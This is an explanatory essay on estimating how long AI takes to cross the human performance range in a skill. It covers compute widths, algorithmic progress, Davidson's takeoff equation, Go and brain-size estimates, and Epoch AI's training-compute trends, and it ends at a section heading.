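# Including algorithmic progress when converting compute widths into AI crossing times

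## How a compute width becomes a crossing time

A crossing time is the number of calendar years between the first AI to perform a task at a weak human level and the first to perform it at the best human level. In chess it was about four decades. Forecasters want to estimate it for other skills before the crossing has happened. One way is to work out how much more computing power an AI needs at the top of the human range than at the bottom (the compute width), then divide by the rate at which computing power grows. People disagree about which growth rate to use, because AI developers make progress every year both by using more computing power and by finding training methods that need less of it.

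Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a large body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) this takes. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), blogger Scott Alexander's essay on why an early AI forecast went wrong. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, two are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

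The human range in a task runs from a stated weak level to the best human level. Its compute width is the ratio of the training compute needed to reach the top to that needed to reach the bottom, in OOMs. Both ends need to be stated because the width depends heavily on where the bottom is. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the board game Go as an example. An intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 Elo points apart (Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins). Each doubling of training compute added roughly 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's Go program, so the range takes four to nine doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. If the range starts at a player a little below professional standard, the gap is 1,400 points and the width is 0.5 to 1.5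 OOMs.

People have long argued about whether human ranges are generally wide or narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that the village idiot and Einstein sit close together on the scale of possible minds. Human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so the engineering effort between one human level and another might be small too. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites the record of game-playing programs as evidence against this view. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Go programs needed around 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about forty to get from respectable amateur to world class. AI Impacts concedes that these are mostly board games. A forty-year crossing could also result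 from slow growth in computing power across a narrow range, and measuring width in compute is meant to separate that explanation from a wide range.

### Why compute goes on a logarithmic scale

OOMs would make a poor ruler for skill if a tenfold increase in compute bought a great deal at one point on the scale and almost nothing at another. In games the exchange rate is fairly steady. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes agents trained at the game of Hex on boards of different sizes. Between random play and perfect play, each OOM of training compute was worth about 500 Elo, which means that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the idea to single-player environments by rating agents through simulated two-player contests, and fits a straight line:

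$$\text{Elo}^*(C) = d \log_{10} C + a$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $d$ is the number of points gained per OOM. On a line like this, a range of 1,000 points has the same compute width wherever it starts.

Language models mostly get percentage scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and a percentage cannot rise in a straight line for ever. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a reason why the logarithm is still the right scale underneath. Start from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and let $L$ be the part of it that more compute can remove. This falls as a power of compute, $L = AC^{-\alpha}$. If a correct answer requires $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row to come out right, and each is an independent draw, the chance of success is $e^{-LT}$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is then close to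 $LT$ when it is small, so that

$$\log(1/\epsilon) \approx \alpha \log C - \log(AT)$$

Every halving of the error rate therefore requires the same multiple of compute, about 90 times under one widely used scaling law. Going from 2% errors to 1% takes roughly the same multiple as going from 4% to 2%, even though the score rises by one point instead of two. This is an idealisation, because real tokens are not independent, but it fits the S-shaped curves researchers find when they plot benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute. These curves are flat near 0% and 100%, so a small error in a benchmark score there produces a large error in the width, measured in OOMs.

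### Effective compute

Suppose researchers find a training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP. A laboratory with a fixed budget of 10^25 FLOP can now train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP under the old method. The laboratory's effective compute has tripled, though its physical compute is unchanged. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a fixed reference algorithm.

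*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the same idea graphically. On a plot of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the whole curve left by the size of the efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain formally. For an old algorithm $A$ and a new one $A'$, the compute-equivalent gain is a function $f(C)$ such that $A'$ with compute $C/f(C)$ matches $A$ with compute $C$. In the laboratory's case, $f$ is 3. Because $f$ can depend on $C$, the gain could be 3 at one scale and 30 at another. The two curves would then not be parallel, and "three times as efficient" would be true only at the scale where someone measured it.

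Such gains compound quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the common estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and illustrates it with a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

An effective-compute figure means little without a stated reference algorithm, like a price index without a base year. Davidson uses 2020 algorithms as the reference and measures effective compute in "2020-FLOP", the number of operations that a given result would have taken with those algorithms.

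In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that each OOM of effective compute raises an AI's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession, based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a field of two million people, the best person is roughly five standard deviations above the median, which would make the range from median to best about 4 OOMs wide. Greenblatt says the guess has "huge error bars". It also assumes that part of each OOM is used to run more and faster copies, so the range might be narrower for an AI developer that used all of it to increase skill.

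### Dividing the width by the growth rate

Let compute grow by a factor $G$ each year, so that after $T$ years it has grown by $G^T$. If the human range is $W$ OOMs wide, the crossing ends when compute has grown by $10^W$ since the first AI at the bottom. Setting $G^T = 10^W$ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{W}{\log_{10} G}$$

or, in words, crossing time equals width in OOMs divided by yearly growth in OOMs.

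When physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow, their growth factors multiply, because the better method applies to every FLOP of the larger budget. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. On a log scale the growth rates add, so 0.65 OOMs a year from physical compute and 0.48 from algorithms make 1.13 OOMs a year.

Chess provides a worked example of the formula because the crossing is complete. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, while the power used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs. At 242 points per OOM, the 1,500-point climb from 1300 to 2800 takes 6.2 OOMs. At 0.14 OOMs a year, that takes 44 years, close to the roughly forty that AI Impacts reports.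 The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the slope and the growth rate both come from the same history they are supposed to reproduce. The study also measures the computing power programs used while playing, and the 242 points include gains from six decades of improvements in chess software. Still, the calculation explains why the crossing was so slow, since computing power for chess grew about a fifth as fast, in OOMs per year, as training compute for language models grows now.

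The formula assumes steady growth. Where growth speeds up or slows down, $\log_{10} G$ has to be the average over the whole crossing.

### Davidson's equation

This form of the method comes from Davidson's work on "takeoff speed", the time between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that can do nearly everything. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report had estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and when developers would have that much. Davidson added a compute requirement for a weaker AI, which turned the single date into an interval. The interval runs from AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to perform all of them. It covers cognitive tasks in general, not the human range in one skill, but it converts into years the same way. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023)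 simplifies the calculation to distance divided by speed, so a best-guess gap of 4 OOMs, crossed at about 0.5 OOMs a year, takes eight years.

The speed has three parts. Effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the FLOP that each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Since the three multiply, their growth rates add:

$$T = \frac{\text{gap}}{g(\text{spending}) + g(\text{FLOP per dollar}) + g(\text{algorithmic efficiency})}$$

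The first two terms in the denominator together make up the growth of physical compute, if training runs stay the same length. Algorithmic efficiency is included from the start as a third term, treated the same way as the other two.

In Davidson's example, a weaker AI needs 10^30 2020-FLOP and a stronger one needs 10^36, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, for a total of 110%. At that rate, crossing the gap takes 12.6 years, which Davidson rounds to 13.

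Davidson's growth percentages are instantaneous rates, like interest that a bank credits continuously instead of once a year. A quantity with instantaneous growth rate $g$ grows by a factor of $e^{gt}$ over $t$ years, so 110% means a factor of $e^{1.1}$, or about 3.0, every year. Dividing 1.1 by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives about 0.478 OOMs a year, so 6 OOMs take about 12.6 years. If 110% were an ordinary annual percentage, the quantity would multiply by 2.1 each year, and 6 OOMs would take 18.6 years.

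Such rates are used because they add exactly. The three components amount to ordinary annual growth of 35%, 49% and 49%. These sum to 133%, but the combined annual growth is 200%, because $1.35 \times 1.49 \times 1.49$ is 3.0. The two conventions nearly coincide for rates under about 10%, but AI growth is so fast that confusing them can shift a forecast by years.

A bad estimate of one term can shift the crossing time by years. John Crox's 2025 revision of the model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, used Epoch AI's measurements to raise the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times. A gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to close at the old rate and under four at the new one. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the shortfall in the early forecasts to algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson had put at about 30% a year when it was closer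 to 200%.

### One width, two answers

If the human range for a skill is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) wide, matching the best humans takes 100 times the training compute that matching weak ones does. Physical compute in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year (five in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026). At 4.5 times a year, or 0.65 OOMs, AI crosses the range in about 3.1 years. Algorithmic efficiency is usually estimated to grow three times a year. Including it raises the growth in effective compute to 13.5 times a year, or 1.13 OOMs, and shortens the crossing to about 1.8 years.

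The 3.1 figure is how long scaling alone would take if developers kept buying compute and training methods did not improve. It is useful to someone who expects research to stall, or who wants to know how much of past progress came from bigger training runs.

A school, employer or government that wants to know when AI will reach the top of a skill needs the estimate that includes algorithmic progress, which is 1.8 years provided the 2 OOMs were measured with one fixed algorithm. Over those 1.8 years, physical compute grows about 14-fold and algorithmic efficiency about sevenfold, which together make up the factor of 100. Training the AI that matches the best humans therefore takes about 14 times as many FLOP as training the one that matched weak humans. Anyone who assumes it takes 100 times as many will expect that AI more than a year too late.

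## What a width estimate holds fixed, and which growth rate it needs

A width of 2 OOMs can take either 1.8 or 3.1 years to cross, depending on how the width was estimated. The shorter time is right if the estimate holds the method fixed and finds that it would need 100 times as much FLOP at the top of the range as at the bottom, because better methods then supply part of that 100-fold increase.

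Suppose instead that a researcher compares two past systems, the first to match weak humans and the first to match the best, and finds that the later one took 100 times as much FLOP. The later system already used the better methods developed in between, and physical compute still had to grow 100-fold, so the longer time is right. Dividing by the faster rate would count those methods twice.

### Deriving the two formulas

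Suppose performance depends only on effective compute, the product $A \times C$ of algorithmic efficiency $A$ and physical compute $C$. If $A$ grows by $a$ OOMs a year and $C$ by $c$, effective compute grows by $a + c$ OOMs a year.

The fixed-algorithm width, $W$, is the distance in OOMs from the bottom of the human range to the top when $A$ stays the same. It is therefore the amount by which the product has to rise. Since both factors grow in practice,

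$$T = \frac{W}{a + c}$$

The historical width, $V$, is the distance in OOMs between the physical compute of the first system at the bottom and that of the first system at the top, which appears $T$ years later. If both were among the largest training runs of their day, physical compute grew by $cT$ OOMs in between. So $V = cT$, and

$$T = \frac{V}{c}$$

The two widths differ by the algorithmic gain over the same years:

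$$V = W - aT$$

Take the usual rates, $c = 0.65$ and $a = 0.48$, and a skill that AI crosses in two years. Effective compute grows by 2.26 OOMs in that time and physical compute by 1.30, so $W = 2.26$ and $V = 1.30$. Of the four possible divisions, two give the right answer:

| Width | Divided by $a + c$ (1.13) | Divided by $c$ (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ = 2.26 OOMs | 2.0 years (correct) | 3.5 years (algorithmic gains left out) |
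| $V$ = 1.30 OOMs | 1.15 years (algorithmic gains counted twice) | 2.0 years (correct) |

The proportional error is the same for narrow and wide ranges. At these growth rates, counting algorithmic gains twice gives 58% of the true crossing time, and leaving them out gives 174%.

A historical width also depends on when the two systems appeared. Imagine a range with a fixed-algorithm width of 1 OOM, and compare a system at the bottom with one that reaches the top three years later. Algorithms have meanwhile contributed 1.44 OOMs, so the later system needs only about a third of the FLOP that the earlier one did. The historical width is negative, although the range of human skill is the same as before. (Here the later system is not the first that could have reached the top, so $V = cT$ fails, but $V$ still equals $W$ minus the algorithmic gain between the two dates.)

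For the same reason, a historical width is a poor basis for a forecast if the mix of physical and algorithmic growth is about to change. Suppose physical compute growth slows to one doubling, or 0.30 OOMs, per year, while algorithms improve as before. Crossing the range in the table would then take 2.26/0.78, or 2.9 years. Dividing the historical width by the new physical rate gives 4.3 years, which is too long because the 1.30 OOMs was hardware's contribution when hardware was growing faster. It is safer to convert $V$ to $W$ by adding $a$ times the number of years between the two systems, and then to divide $W$ by the combined rate.

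Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* contains a real conversion of this kind. GPT-3 took about 100 times the physical compute of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson assumes that algorithms became about three times as efficient between the two, so the gap in effective compute is 300-fold, or about 2.5 OOMs. He then guesses that two more jumps of this size would take AI from performing 20% of language-based tasks to all of them, a width of about 5 OOMs. He lowers this to about 4 because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken less extra compute under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a later finding about how to balance model size against training data. Even a fixed-algorithm width depends on which algorithm is held fixed, and it changes if newer methods scale better than older ones.

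### Go on a single algorithm

Go is a good source of fixed-algorithm widths because one program passed through every human level. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) started from random moves, learned by playing against itself, and eventually won 100 out of 100 games against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. Davidson's width of 1 to 3 OOMs comes from AlphaGo Zero's published Elo curves.

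If players $i$ and $j$ have Elo ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the expected score of $i$ against $j$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 0.91. The 2,800 points between Davidson's intermediate amateur and the world's best player mean odds of ten million to one. Nobody could check this by having the two play each other, so the figure relies on a chain of players in between. It also relies on the assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C, which *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* names as the main limitation of Elo. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, so Elo ratings of its strategies are meaningless.

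Davidson puts the best human at 3,800 points and the start of the professional range at 2,700. His narrower width, 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs, starts at 2,400 points, the level of an advanced amateur. He starts there because he is interested in economic value, and that is roughly where someone could be paid to play. Both widths hold the algorithm fixed, so the combined growth rate applies to both.

These widths look narrow beside results from other games. Davidson's slope of 300 to 700 Elo points per doubling amounts to about 1,000 to 2,300 per OOM, compared with 500 in Hex. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained the same kind of self-play program on Connect Four and Pentago and found a still gentler slope. In both games, playing strength $\gamma$, which is related to Elo rating $r$ by $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, grew as compute to the power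 0.55, or 220 Elo points per OOM. A 2,800-point range would be 5.6 OOMs wide at the Hex slope and almost 13 at the Connect Four slope. Go need not have the same slope as Hex, but part of the difference may come from how people read the Go curves.

### Reading a width from inside one training run

The Hex slope of 500 points per OOM comes from about 200 models of many sizes. Each model's rating followed an S-shaped curve as it trained, and the slope describes the upper edge of all the curves together. Different models form this edge at different budgets. Small networks lead at first because they learn the basics with little compute. A large network starts below the edge and catches up later, so it must climb more steeply than the edge does. Measuring the slope on that stretch of a single curve understates the compute needed to gain skill and makes the human range look too narrow. Later the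 same curve flattens, and a slope measured there makes the range look too wide.

Greenblatt made such an estimate from AlphaGo Zero's training and warned against trusting it. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version of the program rose from 2400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human. If computing power per hour stayed constant, cumulative training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 OOMs, over that period. At Davidson's slope, the same 1,600-point gain takes 0.7 to 1.6 OOMs.

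Greenblatt gives two reasons why the climb can look too fast. First, training programs usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) on a schedule, and skill tends to jump when the rate drops. A shorter run with its own schedule would have had the jump earlier and reached 2400 with less compute. Second, a smaller network might have reached that level with less compute. In both cases the single run overstates the compute needed to reach the bottom of the range, and so understates the width. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and seems to have used more compute to reach both levels.

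Greenblatt also thinks AlphaGo Zero would have progressed several times more slowly per OOM without searching through possible moves during play. This search uses additional compute, which a width in training compute does not include.

To measure the width properly, a researcher would train a separate model for each level, with the best size and schedule for its compute budget, and compare the least training compute needed to reach the bottom level with the least needed to reach the top. Davidson's figures also come from AlphaGo Zero's training curves, so the lower end of his range of 1 to 3 OOMs may be too low.

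Later Go programs show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go* describes new training techniques and compares them with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. It very roughly estimates that the techniques sped up learning as much as fivefold at strong professional level, and almost 100-fold in some earlier parts of training. If the 100-fold gain applied at the bottom of the range, the techniques cut the compute needed to reach the bottom by 2 OOMs and the top by only 0.7, which widened the range by 1.3 OOMs. AI would have reached both ends sooner, with a longer interval between them.

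A fixed-algorithm width also applies only once the algorithm exists. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and surpassed the best players in 2017. Those thirty years are far longer than compute would take to grow by 1 to 3 OOMs at any growth rate discussed so far. For most of that time nobody had a method like AlphaGo Zero's, and a width measured on AlphaGo Zero doesn't include the time needed to invent it. Such widths are more useful for skills that current training methods already improve.

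### Ten stones of Go, and why model size is not compute

Go players also measure the skill gap between two players by the number of extra stones the weaker one needs at the start to make the game even. A commenter on the forum post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* guesses that about ten stones separate an "unusually bad human" from the best. The guess is about what people could achieve with extensive training, so it excludes the improvement from complete beginner to trained player. The commenter roughly estimates that, around the strength of AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor), gaining one stone requires doubling the model size. Ten stones would then require ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, or about 3 OOMs.

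These are OOMs of model size, however. A network ten times as large needs about ten times as many operations to evaluate each position. A larger network is also best trained on more games, so training compute grows faster than size. Neumann and Gros measured this relation in Connect Four and Pentago and found that the best network size grew as training compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63. At that rate, a network 1,000 times as large needs 3/0.625, or about 4.8, OOMs more training compute. Under the Chinchilla law for language models, compute grows with the square of model size, so 3 OOMs of size would correspond to 6 OOMs of compute.

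At 1.13 OOMs a year, the crossing time varies widely: 2.7 years for a width of 3 OOMs, 4.2 years for 4.8 OOMs, and 5.3 years for 6 OOMs. The 4.8 OOM width is the most relevant because it comes from the same family of programs, but it is still a long extrapolation. Neumann and Gros used small, simple networks, and they note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had much smaller networks than would be best for their compute according to the trend they found.

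The ten-stone estimate holds the algorithm fixed, so once someone has converted it into training compute it goes with the combined rate.

### Standard deviations of professional skill

Few skills have anything like Elo ratings for both humans and AI. Greenblatt tries to cover the other skills with a figure of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM. If skill in a profession follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of colleagues, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%.

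To estimate the gain per OOM, Greenblatt took the percentiles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached among human candidates on standard exams, converted each into SDs and subtracted. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the graduate admission test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. These gaps average 1.2 SDs, but they vary widely, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of exams. The verbal result may be too low, because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score.

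Greenblatt then estimates how much compute separated the two models. GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's physical compute, but it was probably also smaller than ideal for its compute budget, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Greenblatt therefore judges it about as good as an efficiently trained model with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4. That gap of 1 to 1.5 OOMs gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. Because the estimate places both models on one scaling curve, the resulting width is a fixed-algorithm width.

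OpenAI's early reasoning models are a similar case. On Codeforces (a programming contest site) and AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. If the company meant physical compute, this is a small historical width, and any improvement in the training method between the two models should be added to it. Each SD would then have taken somewhat more than 1 OOM. The correction is probably small, because the models appeared within months of each other.

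Greenblatt adds three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed to the 1.2 SDs. These additions do not come from the exams, and GPT-4 was more expensive to run than GPT-3.5, at about 20 times the price per token. Greenblatt was estimating the effect of 6 OOMs of purely algorithmic progress, which can make a model cheaper to run as well as more capable. A crossing driven mostly by larger training runs would not bring the same savings.

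The bell curve is a further assumption, and Greenblatt offers an alternative in which each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold. The two versions differ most at the top of the range. In a field of two million people, someone 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th. Going from there to the best, at about 5 SDs, takes 1.7 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM, but 2.6 OOMs at a 20-fold improvement in rank per OOM. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall but suspects they overstate the speed of progress around the best humans, given how long AI has taken to pass through that region before. For a range that starts among experts, the wider figure seems better.

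### Brain size

Some researchers estimate widths without any AI results, from the way human intelligence varies with brain size. They treat a larger brain as a larger model. People's brains differ in size but share nearly the same design, so the comparison holds the learning algorithm fixed, and converting the resulting width into a crossing time requires the combined growth rate.

After a few hours reading the research literature, Davidson concludes that a 10% increase in brain volume might add about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times as large takes 100 times the compute to train, as under the Chinchilla law, that range is 2 OOMs wide.

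Two changes would each halve the 2-OOM width. The first is to assume that learning compute grows only in proportion to brain size, which is perhaps right because a person with a larger brain does not live through more years of experience. The second is to choose a range from 70 to 125. With both changes the width is 0.5 OOMs, which AI would cross in about five months at the combined rate.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on Davidson's report, supports the first change. Across species, animals with more cortical neurons do take longer to develop. Cats, which have 250 million, take about two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, and humans, which have 16 billion, take about eight months. One could see this as larger brains receiving more training data. The reviewer knows of no such pattern among people, and so would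 halve the estimate.

Greenblatt's version of the calculation starts from 1 SD of brain size, which is about 12% of volume and is associated with 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is 20 such steps, or 6 SDs of IQ. Each factor of ten in compute therefore corresponds to 6 SDs if compute grows in proportion to brain size, or about 3 SDs if it grows with the square. Davidson's figure of 110 IQ points per factor of ten is about 7 SDs, roughly in line with Greenblatt's 6.

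The brain comparison disagrees with the record of AI. The range from IQ 45 to 155 is 2 OOMs wide in Davidson's calculation and about 6 at Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, so AI would cross it in under two years on the first estimate and in more than five on the second. Greenblatt gives the AI record more weight, with good reason, because some of the correlation between brain size and IQ isn't caused by size. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same. The brain comparison still raises Greenblatt's best guess for SDs per OOM somewhat.

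Comparisons between species, unlike those between people, need a correction for differences in brain design. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three because evolution may also have improved the design, for a total of about ten. He makes the same adjustment between GPT-2 and GPT-3, where researchers made the improvements.

### From one task to many

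Every width so far concerns a single skill or test score. Davidson's report uses such widths to help estimate a larger gap, between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. The reviewer doubts that they are any use for this. AI has passed through the whole human range in some tasks before reaching the bottom of it in others. The distance between tasks is therefore a separate quantity, which can't be inferred from the width for a single task such as Go.

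According to the reviewer, Go's full range may be too wide a guide, because it includes people who have hardly practised and because only the very best players can make a living from the game. It may also be far too narrow, because it ignores how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. The reviewer would prefer a map of all intellectual work on which height represents difficulty for AI, in OOMs. The gap would then be the difference in height between the highest and lowest points.

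Davidson accepts part of this. He writes that widths within one domain underestimate the gap across all domains, especially for Go, and he also collects evidence on differences between tasks. In one extrapolation of how GPT models improve with scale, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 or 5 OOMs before the last. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the first GPT model but took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, against 10^19, a difference of about 4 OOMs. The reviewer points out that these two differences might add up, which would put the hardest game-like task more than 8 OOMs above the easiest language task.

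The reviewer prefers IQ to Go as a basis for the width, because IQ covers many kinds of work and changes little with practice. But the reviewer accepts an IQ-based width only as a lower bound, and possibly a very loose one. Work varies in how much intelligence it demands of people, and separately in how hard it is for AI relative to people. AI has to cover both, so it must cross a wider range than the IQ range alone.

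The objection matters little for a crossing time in one named task, but it matters when someone applies the result to a whole profession. Suppose that every task in a job has a width of 2 OOMs, and that the hardest task lies 4 OOMs above the easiest. At the combined rate, AI crosses each task in 1.8 years but takes 5.3 years to cover the 6 OOMs between weak human performance at the easiest task and the best human performance at the hardest. For much of that time, the AI is better than any human at some parts of the job and worse than a weak human at others.

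### How to check a published width

A width measured in OOMs of model size, brain size or hours within a single training run should be treated as very rough unless it is converted into the training compute of separate, well-tuned models.

The calculation also depends on which systems are at the two ends of the width. If the same training method produced both, or if the source has already adjusted for better algorithms, the crossing time is the width divided by the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms. If the source compares the actual FLOP of systems from different years, the algorithmic progress between them is added to the width before dividing.

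For example, suppose a system from 2023 matched weak humans at some task after 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and a system from 2025 matched the best humans after 3 × 10^25. The gap in physical compute is 1 OOM. Two years of algorithmic progress at 0.48 OOMs a year add 0.96, so the adjusted gap is 1.96 OOMs. At 1.13 OOMs a year, AI would cross a similar range in about 1.7 years. Dividing only the physical gap by 1.13 would give less than 11 months.

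Some sources state a number of OOMs without explaining where it came from. For these, the results of both divisions can serve as a range.

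## How fast physical training compute grows

The physical rate used so far, 4.5 times a year, is the middle of Epoch AI's range of four to five times a year (0.60 to 0.70 OOMs a year). Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and the FLOP each one took to train. Its main study of the trend uses estimates for 333 "notable" models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model is notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, if it is historically important, or if a widely used product runs on it.

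### Estimating the FLOP of one model

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. Epoch has to work out the rest, by methods set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Where it can, it counts operations. Running a language model on one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

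where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those $N$ includes only the active parameters.

The other main method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Training the image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Chips in large training runs usually reach 30% to 50% of their peak speed. At 30%, training ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

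If a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Inferring compute from scores can make algorithmic progress look like growth in physical compute. A model with a better algorithm scores higher at the same compute, so its compute estimate comes out too high. A forecaster who then adds the rate of algorithmic progress to calculate a crossing time counts some of that progress twice. Epoch limits the problem by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. It declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models on the curve.

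Even Epoch's most confident estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and those it labels speculative by a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. For GPT-4.5, Epoch gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and 2.1 × 10^26 in a later table. The difference is half an OOM, or more than nine months of growth at the usual rate. An error that large can make a historical width badly wrong, because the width depends on only two systems. It affects a trend fitted to hundreds of models less, because independent errors tend to cancel and an error common to all the models shifts the line without changing its slope.

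### Fitting the trend

Epoch plots the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_{10} C = k + gt$$

The slope $g$ is growth in OOMs per year, so $10^g$ is the yearly growth factor. Epoch refits the line to many random resamples of the models to see how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. The intervals below come from those refits, and most are 90% confidence intervals.

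| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 0.72 |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 0.62 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 0.98 |
| Largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 0.70 |
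| OpenAI's largest | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5 to 10.2 | 0.72 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8 to 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Meta's largest | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8 to 10.1 | 0.85 |

A frontier model here is one whose training run was among the ten largest to date by compute when the model came out. Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters.

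Training compute for language models grew much faster than for other models because it started far lower. Language models caught up with the largest systems of any kind around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and their training compute has since grown at about the same rate as the frontier.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they don't account for Epoch's choices about what to include. The recent frontier rate of 4.2 times a year excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3 times a year (0.52 OOMs), which is below the interval.

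Epoch checked the range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At growth of four times a year, the largest training run would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10^25 when Gemini Ultra did. At five times a year, the figures are 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall between these projections. This is a weak test, since the data behind the range included both models. With only the data available in mid-2020, Epoch would have estimated growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models.

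### More chips, longer runs and better chips

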